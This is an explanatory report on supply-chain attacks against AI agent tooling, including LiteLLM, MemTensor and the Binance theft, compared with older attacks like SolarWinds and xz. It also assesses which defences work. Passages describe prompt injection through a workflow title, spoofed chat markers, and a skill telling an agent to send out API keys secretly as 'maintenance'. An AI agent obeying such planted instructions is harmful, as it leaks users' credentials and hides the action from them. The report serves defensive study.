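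BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the code. A project that requested an old version by its tag would therefore have received the new malware. As in AIR's skill experiment, the name stayed the same while what it pointed to changed. A project is safe from this only if it specifies the code's hash instead of a tag.

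LiteLLM's developers had added the scanner Trivy to make their releases safer, but they had not pinned it to any version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, name two further mistakes in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, and that environment held the publishing tokens for PyPI and for LiteLLM's container images as permanent secrets. Trivy could therefore read all of these tokens, although it needed none of them.

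The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and any secrets in environment variables. Version 1.82.7 had its malware in LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also had it in a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even when the user started a Python program that didn't use LiteLLM.

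A mistake in that file helped people notice the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the file and started another, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a user named McMahon published his findings, and the news spread within the hour. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00.

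Zanki (2026) reports in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* that workflows that stole secrets had run in LiteLLM's GitHub project by about 13 March, before the poisoned Trivy release existed on 19 March. TeamPCP may still have got the PyPI token through Trivy, but that can't have been the only breach. LiteLLM's finding that nobody added malicious code to the main branch could still be right, because an attacker can run a workflow from another branch, as happened at Nx. LiteLLM published its explanation within days of the attack and described it as its current understanding.

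### How much LiteLLM's users lost

Okta, which sells login services, estimates hundreds of thousands of malicious downloads, based on 96 million downloads in the previous month. That is about 133,000 an hour, or roughly 710,000 between 10:39 and 16:00, the period Okta used. At the same rate, there would have been only about 89,000 downloads in the 40 minutes before PyPI blocked the packages, so Okta's estimate is probably several times too high. Even 89,000 is an upper estimate, because projects that had pinned an earlier version did not receive the new ones. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it had pinned an earlier version.

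The attackers claimed to have stolen more than 300 GB of data but offered no evidence. Months later, SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal sites, analysed records of the stolen data and found that the collection had begun days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. According to CPO Magazine, the records run from 18:05 UTC on 19 March to 20:09 on 24 March. Fewer than ten of those 122 hours came after the releases. SOCRadar also found that Trivy had already exposed 95% of the organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack.

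Much of what news reports call the LiteLLM breach was therefore probably the Trivy breach. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports exposed credentials at thousands of organisations and names Trivy as the cause in its title. Quite few of these organisations may have lost data only because of LiteLLM, but most would have had to replace their credentials either way.

TeamPCP went on to attack other projects on npm in the following months, according to Datadog Security Labs.

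### MemTensor: a stealer that ran when the agent remembered

*MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes MemTensor's MemOS as an open-source memory framework for language models and agents. One of its packages is a plugin that connects OpenClaw to a memory service. The plugin looks up relevant memories before the agent answers a message and stores new ones afterwards. On 23 September 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of this plugin on npm and one of a related package, MemoryOS, on PyPI.

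The plugin started an infostealer called sckit whenever OpenClaw's gateway started and at each memory lookup. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) quotes StepSecurity's finding that the plugin also passed the malware the gateway's environment variables and, during a lookup, the user's message. The malware searched for npm, PyPI and GitHub tokens, cloud keys, SSH keys and much else.

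A common precaution is to tell npm not to run scripts during installation. Nx's malware and Cline's unwanted OpenClaw both depended on such a script. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm captured npm and PyPI at the same time"), points out that blocking these scripts did not help against sckit, because it did nothing during installation. A scanner that examined only the installation scripts could have missed it. OpenClaw's sandbox would not have contained it either, because plugins run inside the gateway process. The attacker did not have to deceive the agent, since looking up a memory was part of the agent's normal work.

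The attacker got the publishing tokens by rewriting the workflows that used them. A GitHub workflow is a text file in the project, and each branch can have its own version. Someone who may add branches can therefore change the instructions and run them, and if the project has not restricted its secrets to approved branches, GitHub supplies the secrets to the altered workflow as well. SafeDep reconstructed two variants of this:

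- For npm, the attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived branches whose workflow captured the npm token just before publication.
- For PyPI, they prepared changes outside the main branch that did the same with the PyPI token.

Anyone who could edit the project could therefore also publish it. Strumpflohner identifies the same problem as Nx's one critical mistake. The Nx attacker first had to obtain edit permission through a flaw, whereas the MemTensor attacker already had it, and Antipov writes that nobody had confirmed how. 林 (2026) reports in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* ("First supply-chain attack on AI agent memory appears as worm invades npm and PyPI") that the changes came from a maintainer's GitHub account, which shows whose access the attacker used but not how they got it.

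林 dates the malicious activity to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. This seems to be when the releases appeared, not how long people could install them. The Hacker News found the npm versions still available later that day, although PyPI had already blocked its package. Antipov says npm had removed the npm versions by 28 September. The malicious versions were the latest when they were discovered, so anyone who installed the plugin without naming a version would have received one.

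No reliable figure exists for downloads or victims, although MemOS has about 11,500 GitHub stars. The malware could publish infected versions of its victims' own packages. Aikido, the security company that discovered the campaign, found no public project where this had happened, and as of 28 September nobody had confirmed an infected package beyond MemTensor's two.

### Publishing without a stored token

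Nx and Cline responded by removing permanent npm tokens from their pipelines, and LiteLLM began doing the same for PyPI. They now use, or plan to use, what npm and PyPI call trusted publishing. Maintainers tell the registry in advance which workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, it proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no stored token for an attacker to steal or a developer to forget.

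This would probably have prevented the Cline release, which used a token that still worked after a failed attempt to replace it. It offers less protection against attackers who run their own code inside the publishing workflow, as those at Nx and MemTensor did, because that code could request a new credential and publish immediately. Nx therefore now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. LiteLLM is separating its security scans from publishing so that a compromised scanner would have no access to publishing credentials.

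Trusted publishing also lets a project attach provenance, a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced a release. The malicious Nx packages had none, which is how the developers knew the packages had not come through the usual pipeline. But npm does not require provenance, so it installed them. A valid record does not prove that a release is safe either, since Datadog Security Labs found that TeamPCP's later tools could add such signatures to malicious releases.

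In July 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, announced its own measures intended to disrupt these attacks and limit the damage (Ose and Steindler, 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*). Two months later, MemTensor's workflows still used stored tokens for both registries.

A simpler defence for users is to wait before installing new releases. LiteLLM's developers now plan a delay before their own pipeline adopts a new version of any package. A one-week delay would have kept all four malicious releases off a user's machine, since the registries or developers removed or replaced each of them within five days. It would not have helped LiteLLM itself if the attackers had moved an old Trivy tag, because the version would have looked old enough. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. Somebody also has to examine each new release during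 that week, or the delay only postpones the attack.

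## How these attacks compare with older software supply-chain attacks

Attackers were taking over trusted packages years before AI agents were in use. The break-ins at Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and MemTensor resemble those older attacks, but some of the attacks through skills and MCP servers do not. The difference matters because developers have spent years building defences against the older kind.

### Five older attacks

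In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript library with almost two million downloads a week, handed it over to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. On 9 September the new maintainer released a version that relied on a second package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless until malicious code appeared in it on 5 October. The code was encrypted, and the key was the description of a Bitcoin wallet called Copay, so it could be decrypted only there. When Copay's developers built their app, the code inserted itself into the app and looked for the keys of wallets with more than 100 bitcoin. It used an outdated encryption function that caused warnings in other programs, and users traced the warnings to their source in November.

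SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company in 2019 and reached the machine that built Orion. Their program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a malicious version and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and, from March 2020, sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The security company FireEye found the malware in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the malicious update. The attackers broke into far fewer organizations. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

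The security researcher Alex Birsan published a technique called dependency confusion in February 2021. Companies often keep private packages on their own servers and use them alongside public ones from npm or PyPI. Birsan found the names of some private packages in code that companies had accidentally made public, then published packages under the same names on the public registries, with very high version numbers. Many installers downloaded whichever package had the higher version number. Birsan's code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, and sent back only enough information to identify the machine. The companies had invited this kind of testing and paid more than $130,000 in rewards.

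The backdoor in xz, a compression library found on almost every Linux system, took much longer to prepare. From late 2021, a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released two versions with a backdoor in February and March 2024, hiding most of it in files that looked like test data. On systems where the program that accepts SSH logins also loads xz, the backdoor let anyone with a specific secret key run commands as administrator. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and reported the cause on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

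The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025. When installed, an infected package searched the victim's machine for npm, GitHub and cloud credentials and published them in the victim's GitHub account, as the Nx malware had done three weeks earlier. If it found an npm token, it also released infected versions of the victim's packages, so it could spread without further work by the attackers. According to CISA, it affected more than 500 packages. A second version that November left stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub projects, according to Wiz. The malware in MemTensor's packages a year later had the same ability to spread.

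### The attacks side by side

This table leaves out attacks on flaws in a harness, such as the OpenClaw link and the Langflow flaws, because those victims had not installed anything malicious. The time hidden runs from the first malicious release to its public discovery or removal. A blank cell means no reliable figure exists.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | What started the code | What it could use | Time hidden | Reached | Taken or sought |
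|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | The maintainer handed over control | Building, then opening, a wallet app | The app's wallet keys | 6 to 7 weeks | | Bitcoin wallet keys |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Break-in at the company | Running the updated program | Orion's network access | Almost 9 months | Under 18,000 customers | Emails and other files |
| Dependency confusion, 2021 | Names of private packages | Installation | The developer's or build machine's account | | Over 35 organisations | Machine details (a test) |
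| xz, 2024 | Two years as a contributor | An SSH connection | Full control of the server | 5 weeks | | Nothing known |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen npm tokens | Installation | The developer's or build machine's account | About a day | Over 500 packages | npm, GitHub and cloud keys |
| Nx, August 2025 | A command in a title | Installation | The user's account and AI tools | 4 to 5 hours | 2,180 accounts | Credentials and files |
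| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Copied code under the official name | Sending an email | The emails it handled | 8 days | | Copies of emails |
| ClawHavoc, January 2026 | Open registry | A person or agent following set-up steps | The user's account | 5 days for the first skills | | Passwords and wallets |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably a prompt injection | Installation | The user's account | 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Nothing known |
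| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A poisoned scanner | Starting LiteLLM or, in one version, Python | The program's account | 40 minutes | At most 89,000 downloads | Keys and passwords |
| AIR experiment, June 2026 | A skill accepted into a popular collection | An agent reading a changed web page | The agent's access | Until AIR revealed it | About 26,000 installs | Email addresses (a test) |
| Paperclip copies, July 2026 | A lookalike project | An agent opening a set-up guide | The user's account | 3 weeks | | Keys and passwords |
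| MemTensor, September 2026 | A maintainer's GitHub account | Starting the gateway or looking up a memory | The gateway's account | Hours to 5 days | | Keys and tokens |

The agent attacks were discovered sooner than most of the older ones, but probably not because of AI. Shai-Hulud, which did not depend on agents, lasted about a day. Security companies now check new npm and PyPI releases as they appear, which few did in 2018. The attackers also had different goals. Those behind SolarWinds and xz were after particular targets and could wait, whereas a thief who collects keys from everyone is easier to notice. The comparison also includes only attacks that somebody found. A slow attack on agents that began in early 2026 might still be running undetected, as the SolarWinds malware was nine months after it shipped.

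Install counts, such as the 1.7 million for the Paperclip skills, can be much larger than the number of victims. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the malicious update, but the agencies and companies that the White House counted as compromised were about 0.6% of that total. Event-stream was downloaded millions of times, but its malicious code targeted a single app.

### Much of this is old

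Attackers get in largely the same way they did in older supply-chain attacks. Birsan registered names that companies used privately but had never registered in public. The publisher of postmark-mcp took a name that Postmark used on GitHub but had never used on npm, and unrelated accounts on ClawHub published plugins under "@openclaw/". All of these worked because the registries let whoever came first claim a name. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by registering names that models invent, but they have to guess which names a model will produce instead of finding them in leaked code.

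Stolen publishing credentials are just as familiar. Shai-Hulud spread through them, and attackers used them to publish malicious releases of Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and MemTensor. Open registries are older still. npm let anyone publish for years before ClawHub did, and ClawHub launched with hardly any of the checks npm had added by then.

Even AIR's trick of making a skill malicious after people had accepted it has a close precedent in event-stream. The second package in that attack was harmless for almost four weeks, so a reviewer who examined it in September 2018 would have approved it, as reviewers did with AIR's skill.

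Attackers targeting agents have needed much less time to prepare, though. Jia Tan did useful work for about two years before releasing the backdoor. The publisher of postmark-mcp built up a version history in two days, and AIR claims to have prepared its skill in under an hour. This difference has more to do with how new the registries are than with AI. People were looking for skills and MCP servers before many publishers were established, so a newcomer did not stand out.

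Old malicious code also reappears in new software. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a VS Code extension that someone submitted to VirusTotal in March 2026. It contained peacenotwar, protest software from the 2022 sabotage of the JavaScript library node-ipc. The code only leaves a file with a political message, but more than a week later no antivirus engine had flagged the extension. Since scanners can miss a widely publicised, four-year-old payload in an extension, their failure to detect a malicious skill is not always due to something specific to skills.

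### What agents change

People who argue that agents are a new problem often cite four differences, some newer than others: attackers can write in plain language, agents have no fixed boundary between data and commands, they have standing access to many accounts, and they install software themselves.

Earlier supply-chain attackers worked hard to hide their code from people who could read it. The event-stream attacker encrypted it, Jia Tan disguised it as test data, and the SolarWinds attackers kept it out of the stored source. A skill's author can write the harmful instruction openly in plain language and give it a respectable reason. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill that told the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance", and to keep this from the user, supposedly to avoid confusion. The file had been on VirusTotal for almost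 two months with no detections. Google sells the scanner that caught it, so the example favours Google's product, but a search for known malicious code finds nothing in such a file because the harmful part is an ordinary written instruction.

Criminals have always used plain language to deceive people, and a fake set-up instruction that tells someone to paste a command is ordinary fraud. Most ClawHavoc skills also led to familiar malware, a rented infostealer that 16 antivirus engines recognised. But such instructions can now reach an AI agent with permission to run commands, perhaps before any person sees them.

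**Data and commands.** The break-ins at Nx and Cline started in almost the same way, with an automated job processing a title that any stranger could write. Nx's workflow copied the title into a shell command, so the shell ran part of it. Programmers have known how to prevent this for decades. They pass the title to the command separately, as a variable, so the shell treats it as text whatever it contains. Database programmers solved the equivalent problem in the same way.

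Cline's workflow gave the title to a model, and no equivalent fix exists for a model. A programmer can put the title in quotation marks, label it as untrusted and tell the model not to obey it, but the model still has to work out which words count as instructions. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which a stranger's text imitates the labels. The text includes the special markers that normally separate the user's words from a tool's output, so the model may take the attacker's sentence for the user's. Better models resist more of these attacks. Still, Nx's developers could fix their vulnerability completely with a small change, while Cline's developers had to remove the workflow. This difference seems to be the clearest case of something new, even if "command injection" fairly describes both attacks.

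Agents have standing access to many accounts at once, but this risk is not new. Orion needed broad access to a network to monitor it, and build servers and password managers have the same problem. The main difference is who now runs the software. Companies that installed Orion usually had administrators who knew it was sensitive, whereas an OpenClaw owner may be a designer who connected email, a calendar and a payment account in one afternoon.

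This access also makes some attacks simpler. The SolarWinds malware had to contact its operators, wait for commands and move through the network. postmark-mcp needed only one line of code, because its users had already connected it to the service that sent their mail.

Package managers have long installed software that users didn't choose themselves. People who used event-stream got flatmap-stream without choosing it, and most people who had LiteLLM on their machines got it along with something else. But a package manager works from a list written by a programmer, and it will install the same thing tomorrow. When an agent installs an MCP server, the name may come from the model's memory and not be written down anywhere a reviewer or scanner would look. In Glow Labs' transcripts, some agents chose abandoned servers without any attacker's involvement. With AIR's skill, the agent took installation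 instructions from a page that was not part of any package.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft on record gives some evidence on these questions, though less than the headlines suggest. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company published a report on 3 November. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attack went as follows:

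1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched for a developer tool and downloaded a version that the attackers had altered. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews at a company that did not exist. The "coding test" at the end contained malware.
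3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used one developer's stolen credentials on the other's computer and ran a script against the service that signs transfers. In four minutes it moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets. Other currencies followed, and the last transfer came almost four hours after the first.

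Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that only the third step contained anything new, because the attackers used their victim's own AI tool. Segal called the rest classic: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in discussing fake interviews. But this assessment does little to promote that system, and Segal also said that anyone offering a reliable way to recognise a fake employer "is guessing".

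Binance's account supports Segal on the order of events but does not show how much the AI tool mattered. No published description covers what the tool was, what it could reach, or whether the attackers tricked it or simply used it with the engineer's login. If it could deploy code to colleagues' machines, an ordinary remote administration program with the same permission might have worked just as well. The theft is therefore decent evidence for the point about standing access, that a company's own AI tools can widen a break-in. It provides no evidence about prompt injection or malicious skills.

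Segal also called it the first large incident in which the use of a victim's AI tools "appears in the public record at all". Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large, because 14 months earlier the Nx malware had prompted its victims' coding agents to search for secrets. That malware reached more than 2,000 accounts, although nobody knows how often the agents carried out the search.

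The headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) overstates AI's role in the first step of the attack. According to Landymore, the June victim wanted a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a package manager for Macs. The AI tool was bait, and an advertisement for any program that engineers want would have worked as well. Binance also caught that infection, and the computer that the attackers used in October belonged to someone who had been applying for a job.

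The attackers may have used AI as well. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean groups use AI to research and deceive targets. The FBI blames one of those groups for the theft, and North Korea denies it. This is consistent with Segal's statement that none of the other steps "required a model", because people ran fake job interviews long before models could help with them.

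Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, came out within hours of the theft and mentioned a single compromised laptop. Its later report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, calls the attack "a sophisticated, multi-stage campaign" and not "a simple phishing incident". Both accounts can be true, since the investigation had progressed by then. But a company that has lost $6.3 billion has reason to emphasize the attackers' skill over its own mistakes, and Segal's list includes reused credentials and a careless permission.

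Segal repeats the long-standing advice to run a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer. This would have contained the September malware, and it would also contain a fake MCP server. Segal also notes that an engineer who suspects an interview was fake has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop to report it, which can delay detection. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report.

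### Which older defences still work

Pinning a package to one version would have protected existing users of Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and MemTensor's plugin by keeping them on the last good release until they chose to upgrade. It would also have protected LiteLLM from the poisoned scanner, but only if its developers had specified a hash. It would have helped only the earliest users of postmark-mcp, and it would not have stopped AIR's changed web page or most ClawHavoc skills, since those skills were malicious from the first version. Users of the abandoned MCP servers are already stuck on a flawed version, because no new release will ever fix it.

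A digital signature proves that a file came from whoever holds a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. SolarWinds is the standard example of the limits of signing, because the company signed the malicious update with its real key. In a similar way, the attackers apparently got Binance's signing service to authorise the transfers, since Binance found no sign that anyone had stolen a wallet's private key.

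Signatures would have stopped the Cline and Nx releases if the developers had kept their signing keys away from the publishing tokens and installers had refused unsigned versions. LiteLLM's key would have had to be outside the environment where the scanner ran, or the scanner could have read that too. On ClawHub, a signature would have confirmed that hightower6eu's uploads came from that account. It would also have confirmed that AIR wrote the brand-landingpage skill, but it would not have covered instructions the agent later read from an outside page.

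The malicious Nx packages lacked provenance records, which prove a package's origin, so npm could have rejected them if it had required those records. A strict requirement would probably have stopped the Cline and LiteLLM releases too, because the attackers published with stolen tokens rather than through the projects' own pipelines. The MemTensor attack would have been harder to stop this way because the attacker could run altered workflows inside the real project. A check would have had to confirm the branch as well as the project's name.

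When the publisher is malicious, the record is accurate but mostly useless. It would have shown that postmark-mcp came from a developer's copy and not from ActiveCampaign, but that helps only users who check. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the genuine build machine appeared to be building the genuine source. Detecting that kind of attack requires building the program again on a separate machine and comparing the results. Skills are not built, so there are no builds to compare, and AIR's attack was not in the files anyway.

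Nx now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. This rule would have stopped the malicious releases at Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, and kept Shai-Hulud from spreading by itself. It would probably have stopped MemTensor's as well, though that depends on how the attacker got into the maintainer's account. Attackers can still trick people into confirming. A week before Shai-Hulud appeared, an attacker used a fake npm login page to get a maintainer's password and one-time code, then published malicious versions of chalk and debug, two of the most widely used JavaScript packages.

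Two-factor authentication does not stop attackers who publish under their own accounts, as in ClawHavoc, AIR, the Paperclip copies and postmark-mcp. It also would not have stopped the event-stream and xz attackers, because the maintainers had given them the right to publish.

A one-week waiting period would have kept out the malicious Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and MemTensor releases. It would have been about a day too short for postmark-mcp, which Koi reported eight days after it turned malicious. The malicious Paperclip skills also outlasted the waiting period, staying up for three weeks. Waiting longer made AIR's skill look safer, because it was older and had more installs by the time the page changed.

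Waiting to adopt new versions had one great success against the older attacks, when it kept the xz backdoor out of the stable editions of Linux that most servers run. The backdoor stayed hidden for five weeks, much longer than a one-week wait would cover, but those editions take months to adopt a new version of a library, and Freund found the backdoor before they did. He found it because he was running the new version and noticed a half-second delay. Far fewer people examine skills than test Linux, and early users would see nothing wrong with a skill that misbehaves only when a certain page changes.

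Code review is another old practice that could extend to agents' files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organisations specify which of these files a project may contain and review each one before merging it. This would catch a new hook or a server command altered by a colleague. It would have been less useful against AIR's skill, which a human reviewer approved.

They also recommend giving coding agents access only to the files and services they need. SolarWinds customers could have used the same principle. CISA later concluded that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralised the malware by cutting it off from its operators. A similar limit would have kept AIR's script from reporting back and the Paperclip malware from sending out the keys it found, though it would not have stopped postmark-mcp.
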